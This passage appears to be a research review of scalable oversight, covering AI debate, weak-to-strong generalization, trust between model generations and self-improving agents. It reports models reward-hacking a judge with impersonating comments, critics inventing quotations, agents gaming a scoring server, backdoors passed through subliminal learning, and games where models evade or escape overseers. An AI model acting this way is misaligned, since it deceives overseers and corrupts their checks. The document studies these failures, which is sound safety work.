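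Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of *x* up to its square root into 100 ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. Bob says that exactly one does, and gives each range a 1 percent chance of containing it. Alice cannot find the factor either, so whichever range she disputes is probably empty. She can object that Bob gave her true claim that the range is empty only 99 percent, but that gains her almost nothing, so Bob has kept her from benefiting from the lie without knowing where the flaw is.

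Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average gains low, whatever she argues, without needing much more computing power than she has. They also prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob, but only if she can answer every subquestion that might come up and her argument is stable.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If all 100 steps of an argument must hold, ρ is 100, because even when each step has only a 1 percent chance of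 being wrong, it could be certain that one of them is. Alice's argument about the ranges has this form.

The protocol rejects fragile arguments even when they are true, because Bob can defeat them by spreading small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

The conditions are strict. Suppose ρ is 4 and the debate goes three levels deep. To guarantee that Alice answers correctly more than 90 percent of the time, each of her two conditions may fail on at most about 1 question in 12,800. Training must also bring both players within about 0.00008 of their best possible payoff, on a scale from −1 to 1. Bob's extra computation contains a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The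 theorem also assumes the human's final judgment is correct, as the earlier theory did.

### When a critic helps a weaker model

Early experiments with language models gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models defended different answers to a question. These debates helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, often a wrong one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a finding that judges agree more with stronger consultants and become less accurate as a result.

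Some of debate's advantage in these studies came from debaters quoting a text the judge had never read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weak models as judges. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the condition that separates successes from failures. In their experiment, a strong model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its answer, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree before the judge decided. They tested five pairs of models and scored the judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong answers.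 Compared with consultancy, the version without a critic, debate raised the score by about 14 to 16 percentage points for three pairs. For the other two, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, neither significant.

Debate helped only where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two failed pairs, judges mostly summarised the critic's claims as though they were testimony. In the successful pairs, the main benefit was that judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from a single critique. These conditions fit the results for all five pairs, but Elasky and colleagues present them as a hypothesis because five is a small number.

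Some judges may do better when AI consultants collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants worked through their differences step by step. For one pair of consultants, this method did 6.3 percent better than debate on average with the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse with the stronger ones.

### Training models to debate

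The models in these studies had not been trained to debate, so the results give little evidence about what happens once a model learns what wins. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and received a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

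The baseline model soon learned to deceive the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, it inserted them in about 90 percent of cases. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse.

Peak accuracy rose modestly, from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because people who lack the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

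However, this worked only with a word limit on the critic. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces a critic that exploits the judge by default. In a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

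A weaker judge made the problem worse. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length, the critic began to invent quotations and accuse the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy, although the solver then used capital letters and accusations too. This is some evidence that a refutation can make up for a weak judge, and it suggests that accuracy can improve without the debaters becoming honest.

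Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive falsehoods may be much harder to spot in questions of value or open-ended research than in mathematics, which has definite answers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### People as judges

Two studies from October 2026 tested debates between AI systems on human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 participants in total, on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate, a statistically significant gain, and went from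 51.3 to 48.8 percent after consultancy.

With two options, guessing would give 50 percent, so people were not much better than chance even after the debate. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase there, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant. Groups did better with weighted voting, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

The results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that decline could be due to chance. These models already answered most questions correctly, so they had fewer errors for a debate to correct and more right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

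Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked how far style alone could move a verdict. They used detective stories with known culprits and gave both debaters the same evidence. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style: it repeated an early framing, used logical fallacies, added jargon or wrote at greater length. Across 369 participants, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulative side, whether or not it was right, despite the opponent's presence.

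The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and none of the four styles had a significant effect on its own. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a typical debate may contain weaker ones. But training a model to win debates would select for effective manipulation in much the same way. The opponents in this study also did not respond to the new style, whereas a trained opponent might have exposed it.

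### Is checking easier than producing?

Many solutions are much easier to check than to find. For example, anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them. But the solver has to supply something easy to check, and in many tasks it doesn't. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Finding a flaw in the reasoning wasn't enough, because flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. The judge might then have to solve the problem itself, which removes the advantage of checking.

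How well a judge checks solutions also depends on how well it can solve the problems itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined solutions that reach the correct answer to a science problem by a shortcut that skips the reasoning the problem was meant to test. AI judges tended to miss such shortcuts on problems they could not solve themselves. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60 to 65 percent of the mistakes made by the three best small judges were acceptances of a wrong answer, a bias that would lead an overseer to reward errors it does not understand.

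Elasky and colleagues tested the claim more directly. Whether debate helped depended on how much better the critic was than the judge at checking answers, and on whether the judge verified what the critic said. How much better a model was at checking answers than at producing them did not predict whether debate would help. In the critic-judge pairs where it did, the critic often supplied something concrete, such as an input that would make a program fail.

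A critic may also recognize a wrong answer but fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues gave their critic access to the correct verdicts during training. It learned to classify solutions accurately, but when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy.

People may have a similar difficulty. In conversations between people and language models, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were initially unsure, models were just as persuasive arguing for a falsehood as for the truth. Falsehoods were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. But people were at least 90 percent sure of only 21 percent of their initial answers, and 45 percent of those answers were wrong. The models had no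 opponent, so the result doesn't refute the central claim of debate. It does mean that an unsure judge has little protection against a lie unless the opponent can point to something the judge can check.

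## What does training a strong model on a weak model's labels show?

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels is often more accurate than the weaker model. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. It suggests that people might get good work from an AI system without being able to check all of it, but it is much weaker evidence about whether to trust the system. The experiments measure success against correct answers that a real overseer would lack, and they test a model's ability rather than its goals.

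Debate is meant to improve the overseer's judgments, whereas weak-to-strong methods train the stronger model on flawed judgments and depend on it to generalize correctly from them.

### OpenAI's experiment of 2023

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study the supervision of superhuman systems before any existed. They worked at OpenAI, and they cited "Embedded Agency" among earlier works that had faced this problem directly, but only in theory or in toy examples. They replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and the superhuman system with a large one. Each experiment had three steps:

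1. They trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained the large model, the student, on those labels alone.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could do. This result is the ceiling.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

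If the teacher scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that scores 70 percent has recovered half the gap. The measure is unstable when the gap is small. If the teacher scores 78 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, one percentage point is half the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on three types of task.

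| Task | Gap recovered with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence term, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
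| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the preferences, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

In plain training, a "yes" from the teacher always pushes the student towards "yes". The confidence term also rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, so a student that strongly favours "no" can keep that answer. This works only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the teacher. When the teacher and student were close in size, the method did slightly worse than plain training.

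The last task in the table, reward modeling, matters most for alignment because it is the closest to how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. A reward model predicts people's preferences, and developers train chatbots to produce answers that it scores highly. The method did worst on this task. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual training on human ratings would probably scale poorly to superhuman systems. They offered their improvements as evidence that progress was possible, and did not recommend using them in practice.

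### When the student copies the mistakes

Plain training rewards the student for matching every label, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, it should learn to reproduce the teacher exactly and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the teacher. Its accuracy often rose early in training, then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping each run at its highest accuracy would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires the correct answers.

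Other researchers found copying to be a more serious problem. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports that students learned to copy their teachers' mistakes, which limited the students' accuracy.

The student's results depend on the type of mistakes in the teacher's labels as well as the number. Suppose a teacher mislabels 30 of every 100 film reviews. If the mistakes are random, the student can find no pattern in them and learns mainly from the correct majority. If the teacher always mislabels the longest reviews, the student can learn to get long reviews wrong too. Burns and colleagues found that students' results varied widely across sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different patterns of error.

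In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warned that this might not hold when people supervise a more capable system. Their students had little practice at imitating small language models, but a system trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. It could learn to give the answer its supervisor expects. Researchers who study eliciting latent knowledge worry about the same failure.

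In an extreme test, a sentence added to each question gave away the teacher's answer, making it trivial to copy. Plain training then recovered 0.2 percent of the gap, down from about 20 percent without the added sentence. With the confidence term, students recovered 4.6 percent, down from about 80 percent.

They also worried that their tasks were too familiar. The students had probably read similar science questions and answers, written by people, during their original training. No such text would exist for knowledge that only a superhuman system has, so that knowledge might be harder to bring out. A test with images was somewhat reassuring. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled pictures for a newer model that had learned only from unlabelled images, and the newer model still recovered about half the gap.

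### Why disagreement can be a gain

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proved that, under certain conditions, a student's error must be lower than its teacher's by at least the amount by which the student fails to fit the teacher's labels, called the misfit.

Suppose a student has to price two identical houses, each worth $400,000. The teacher labels one $700,000 and the other $300,000. The student's earlier training has taught it that identical houses cost the same, so it can only give one price for both. The price that fits the labels best is $500,000. In units of $100,000, the average squared errors are:

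- Teacher against the truth: (3² + 1²)/2 = 5
- Student against the teacher's labels (the misfit): (2² + 2²)/2 = 4
- Student against the truth: (1² + 1²)/2 = 1

The student's error is 4 lower than the teacher's, which is exactly the misfit. In general, if *d* is the average squared difference between two sets of answers, the theorem states that

*d*(student, truth) ≤ *d*(teacher, truth) − *d*(student, teacher)

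The proof treats every possible set of answers as a point in space. The student can reach only the points in a certain region, which contains the correct answers but usually not the teacher's labels. Training takes the student to the point in that region closest to the labels.

The student, the truth and the labels form a triangle. Its angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise moving the student slightly towards the truth would bring it closer to the labels. Pythagoras' theorem, extended to obtuse angles, then gives the inequality.

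This argument needs the region to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside. The region is convex when developers adjust only the last layer of a network. The theorem also assumes numerical answers and a training process that finds the best possible fit. Charikar and colleagues proved a looser version for finite data and for students that can only approximate the truth. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification and partly relaxed the convexity condition.

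The most important condition is that the student can represent the truth but not the teacher's mistakes. If the student could price each house separately, it would copy both labels and gain nothing. If the houses were really worth $700,000 and $300,000, a student that could only give both the same price would still answer $500,000. Its misfit would still be 4, but that would now measure how much less accurate it was than the teacher, whose labels were right. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models in their experiments, making the better one the teacher, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy.

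An overseer who sees a large disagreement therefore can't tell from its size whether the student has corrected the labels or made them worse. Charikar and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing among students trained by different teachers: pick the student with the smallest difference between its teacher's error and its own misfit. On a test of predicting a chemical property of molecules, this rule picked the best of eight students. But measuring the teacher's error requires correct answers.

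A student can also outdo its teacher in other ways. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in simple models that a student can correct a teacher that has fitted its own data too closely. The student can also learn the easy features of a task from the teacher and supply the hard ones from its earlier training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes the result as a combination of the two models' different knowledge. A student that starts at 60 percent and learns from a teacher at 70 percent could reach 75 if each has learned things the other hasn't.

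### Unfamiliar data and selective trust

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested what happens to a strong student when its weak teacher labels data unlike its own training data. They trained the teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs corrupted in 19 different ways. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, the student trained on those labels ended up less accurate than its teacher.

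Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers. The student first learns from the examples on which all the teachers agree, then adjusts how much weight to give each teacher as it trains. On unfamiliar data, RAVEN beat the best alternative by 33 to 57 percent, depending on the task. In most cases the most accurate teacher received the most weight, although the student had no information about which one that was. The weighting relies on differences between the teachers, so if they all make the same mistake, the student learns it in the opening phase and no weighting can remove it.

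Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, filter the teacher's labels individually. They train a small network on questions with known answers. The network uses the teacher's internal state at the end of each answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. They then apply it to different questions without known answers and keep only the labels it rates highest.

Their largest student in one family of models answered 73.8 percent of general knowledge questions correctly without further training. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised this only to 74.7 percent, but the filtered labels raised it to 80.9 percent, close to the 81.2 percent the student reached when trained on correct answers. The filtered labels thus recovered 96 percent of the improvement that correct answers gave, and the random ones 12 percent.

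These percentages are not comparable with those from 2023, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure from the untrained student's accuracy, while Burns and colleagues measured from the teacher's. The teacher here scored only 43.1 percent, so under the older formula the untrained student would already have recovered 81 percent of the gap. A high score on that formula may therefore reflect the student's existing ability rather than anything it gained from the teacher.

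The filter worked when the new questions had the same format as the old ones, as with two multiple-choice tests. It worked less well when the format changed, such as from multiple choice to chess puzzles. It also uses the teacher's internal activations, and a human teacher has nothing equivalent for the network to read. A version for human teachers would need some other sign of when their judgments are reliable.

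### AI agents that look for better methods

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents had found much better methods than the researchers had. The task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The student was a small open model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the teacher had half a billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. Their best method recovered 97 percent of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

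One of their methods, which recovered 93 percent, relies on the principle that a judge comparing two replies should give the same verdict whichever comes first. The method repeatedly makes small random changes to the student and favours those that make the student's verdicts confident and independent of the order. This part of the method needs no correct answers.

The agents had no access to the correct answers either, but they could submit predictions any number of times to a server that scored them against those answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set therefore worked more like a tuning set. Some agents trained many versions of a model with different random starting numbers and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed a single prediction to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. The comparison with the researchers was also uneven,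 because the agents spent 800 hours in total on the search, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would have spent 112.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports how the methods performed on tasks that the agents had not worked on. The best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, where the researchers' result was about half as high. Another method recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues allowed some adjustment of settings for each new task.

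The researchers kept mathematics and coding for these later tests because the agents found ways to solve those tasks without using the teacher. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and told the student to choose it. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries, but none of them had predicted these tricks.

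A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own training systems was less successful, producing a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes the method used in this trial as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report, that method had recovered 78 percent on the original task, so the trial doesn't show whether the record-setting method would work at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge properly, because they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between replies.

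Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem that is unusually well suited to automation because a single number measures success. It hopes better weak-to-strong methods could later be used to train agents to judge research that has no such number. But agents find those methods by improving a score based on correct answers. Someone would still need a reason to believe the methods work where no score exists, and so far they haven't always carried over even between tasks that have one.

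In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude agents train models to do better on public tests of alignment failures, such as answering confidently without signalling what they don't know. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests, and Anthropic held others back to check the results. The tests came from different sources to make it harder for an agent to do well by exploiting a quirk of one test rather than changing the model's behaviour. The researchers still have to choose tests that capture the failure they care about.

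### What a real overseer could observe

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) notes that weak-to-strong generalization is hard to verify if people don't know the correct answers. A real overseer could not calculate the performance gap recovered, because both the student's score and the ceiling depend on those answers.

Suppose the teacher answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right, and the student disagrees with it on 30. Exactly one of them is right each time they disagree. The student could therefore have anywhere from 30 answers right, if the teacher was right in every disagreement, to 90, if the student was, and the overseer would see the same 30 disagreements in either case.

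Settling the disputes would show whether the student or the teacher did better. If the student is right on 20 of the 30 and the teacher on 10, the student scored 10 points higher, and nobody has to check the other 70 questions. Settling a random sample of the disputes would give an estimate of the difference. The overseer could pay specialists to examine them, wait for events to settle some, or hold a debate about each. But the overseer would still not know how much better the student could have done, or learn anything about the mistakes that student and teacher share, of which there are 20 in this example.

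Burns and colleagues proposed checks that don't require knowing the correct answers. A good student should be able to disagree with wrong labels, and its answers should be consistent with one another. The agents' method of swapping two replies tests for consistency, but a judge that always preferred the longer reply would pass. Passing a consistency check is therefore only weak evidence that the answers are right, although failing one is good evidence that something is wrong.

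The overseer could also test the whole method on questions that people can answer, withholding the answers and counting how often it succeeds. A good track record supports relying on the student for similar questions, but it falls well short of the conditions for letting another reasoner make every decision. The questions people most need help with are likely to differ from those they can already answer, and the corrupted photographs show how a method can fail when the material changes.

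All this evidence concerns accuracy. Burns and colleagues wanted the teacher to bring out what a model already knew, not to give it new abilities, and they assumed that a model fresh from its original training would be highly capable but have no long-term goals. Such a model would have no reason to behave well in training in order to pursue something else later. They did not claim that this assumption was true by default. If it is false, a student could understand the task perfectly, recover the whole gap, and still act against its overseer when the stakes are high enough. Robust delegation has to rule out that possibility, which Burns and colleagues excluded by assumption.

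They also assumed that researchers could either make the concept a student learns robust enough for another system to optimise against, or solve alignment with only a little such optimisation. They measured how accurately their reward models predicted preferences, but did not train a chatbot to maximise the predicted scores. Goodhart's law gives reason to expect that a reward model could predict preferences accurately and still be a poor target for that training.

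OpenAI's plan at the time was to use weak-to-strong methods, or others such as scalable oversight, to align the first model able to automate alignment research. Researchers would then check the model separately with adversarial tests and by inspecting its internal workings. If it passed, they would have it do the research needed to align much more capable systems.

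## Does trust carry over from one generation of models to the next?

Trust in one generation of models gives only limited reason to trust the next, because each handover can fail and the risks add up. If each handover has a 95 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent. At 99 percent per handover, it is about 90 percent. At least one failure becomes more likely than not by the fourteenth handover at 95 percent, and by the sixty-ninth at 99 percent.

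The inductive argument for amplification works only if every step from one model to the next holds. In the descending chain of theories, each step was at least certain. Nobody can prove that a trained model will pass on its good properties, so we have to ask how likely each step is to fail and whether anyone would notice.

### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities is right only if the outcomes of the handovers are independent. If each handover succeeds 95 percent of the time, the chance that all ten succeed can be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent. It is 95 percent if a single hidden flaw determines whether they all succeed or all fail, and 50 percent if no two failures ever coincide.

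Shared flaws do more damage when they affect the checks within a single step. Suppose three models inspect a successor and each misses 5 percent of dangerous defects. If their misses are independent, all three miss a given defect once in 8,000 cases. If they learned from the same data and have the same blind spot, all three may miss it once in 20 cases, and the second and third inspections add nothing.

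The probability that a handover succeeds can also change along the chain. Successors may become harder to check as they become more capable, so the probability might start at 99 percent and fall by one percentage point at each later handover. The chance that ten handovers all succeed is then about 57 percent. If people instead notice and undo half of the failures in the 95 percent chain before the next handover, the overall figure rises from 60 to about 78 percent.

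### Overseers that vouch for stronger ones

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates the probabilities from games between language models. Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard, and the system that tries to evade oversight the Houdini. They rate both on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Houdini's rating is *D* points above the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

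Two equal players each win half the time, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of games.

Each model receives separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. The researchers compare these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They model skill at a game as flat until a player is capable enough to take part, then rising in a straight line with general ability, and levelling off once the player has mastered it. The slopes of the Guard and Houdini lines show which side gains more from extra ability.

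| Game | The Houdini's task | The Guard's task | Who gains more from general ability | Chance that oversight succeeds across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Eliminate four of the five villagers without being voted out | Identify the killer and vote it out | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argue for an assigned answer | Pick the right answer | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malfunction in a working program | Flag the program as suspicious | Houdini | 10.0% |
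| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | Guard | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis did better mainly because more of their altered programs worked. They were no better at hiding the backdoors that worked.

The last column already assumes the best possible chain. A trusted Guard oversees a slightly stronger Houdini, which becomes the trusted Guard for the next step, and all the steps have to succeed. In one of the paper's examples, the final model is 500 general points above the first Guard. A Guard has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and both sides gain one point in the game for every general point. The formula then gives these results:

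| Number of steps | Houdini's lead at each step | Guard wins each step | Guard wins every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |

Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard but add more games it could lose. Its chance of winning each game stays below 76 percent, its chance against an equal, however small the steps become. Two steps therefore work best here, but the result is still poor.

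Engels and colleagues played only single games and multiplied the results, and they warn that errors in a real chain could compound or cancel out. They also told the Houdinis to deceive, and a model that became deceptive through training might behave differently. Finally, they assume that once a Guard has caught or stopped its opponent, that opponent can be trusted to guard the next one. In practice, someone would have to retrain the opponent first and check whether the retraining had worked.

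### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A successor can also acquire a trait that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can transmit a preference to another through data that has nothing to do with the preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same procedure:

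1. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answered "cat", although an overseer who inspected its training data would have seen only numbers. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden transfer can still occur after the text is faithfully paraphrased, and even when the text's meaning contradicts the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other researchers have also transmitted abilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) this way.

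The original effect required teacher and student to share a base model, the network from which further training starts. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) still describes transfer as most consistent between models with the same origin, but cites a case of transfer between different models when the teacher's answers covered many subjects. A company that trains each generation from scratch would therefore face less risk than one that derives several versions from the same base, but may still face some.

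Testing the student for the teacher's trait may not be enough. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers preferred particular colours, and students sometimes picked up a stronger preference for a related colour than for the teacher's own. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing ways to prevent the transfer also require people to know which trait to look for. One adds the teacher's secret instruction to the student's training examples, so somebody must know the instruction.

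Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree that standard audits of training data would miss the signal. But for data they produced by pushing the teacher's internal activity in a chosen direction, they found that the changes the data would make to a model correlated with that direction. An auditor might use this correlation to detect a trait that is invisible in the text.

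Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They found it when they trained students with LoRA, a method that saves computation by leaving the original network fixed and training a small correction to it. The effect was strongest when the correction was neither very simple nor very complex, and it disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on context. In one run, a student trained under the standard instructions of Qwen, an open model, mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers when given those instructions again. Without them the figure was 13 percent, and before training it was 9 percent.

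These results make it unlikely that subliminal learning would accidentally spread a preference through every future generation, but they don't rule this out for commercial models. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose the methods behind the training service they used, so Nief and colleagues had to study open models. An animal preference is also easy to test for, whereas a backdoor passed from a model to its successor could go undetected by every ordinary test, and a later overseer from the same family might have it too.

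### From proofs of improvement to tests of it

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine set the strictest standard for accepting a successor by requiring a proof that each rewrite is worthwhile. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts that nobody found a feasible way to build one before powerful language-model agents arrived. The best-known system inspired by the Gödel machine dropped the proof requirement.

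That system is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. A coding agent would seem to benefit from a new testing tool, for example, but a tool built for one setting may confuse it in another. Their system tries each change on programming problems:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
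2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
3. The child takes the tests. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise, the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20 percent, and scored 30.7 percent on another benchmark, Polyglot, up from 14.2 percent. Progress levelled off early when the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the changes. The improvements also helped when the researchers switched the agent's language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent.

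Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepted only better successors would have rejected them and lost all their descendants, including the best agent. The system could tolerate these failures because it kept the earlier agents and ran everything in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad agent could do little harm. A company that gives a successor real work cannot undo everything the successor has done by going back to the previous version.

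The language model inside the agents and the procedure for choosing parents stayed fixed. The agents rewrote only the tools and working methods around the model, so the experiment is a mild case of building a successor. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that the process could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next if the tests fail to capture properties such as safety.

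The tests were also less reliable than assumed. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the benchmark that people had screened, and described all of its problems as solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

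Leaked problems alone can't easily explain the gain, because the first and last agents used the same model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. Faulty tests are more worrying for the method in general, because they can reward an agent for passing the test without solving the problem. A system that builds new agents from the top scorers would pass this behavior on.

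Later systems go further in both selection and self-modification. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive a whole clade is, meaning an agent and its descendants. Another system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The more of this process a system can change, the more important it is that it cannot edit the test that decides which version survives.

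### Claude as author, reviewer and judge

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how much the company already relies on its models to develop later ones. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

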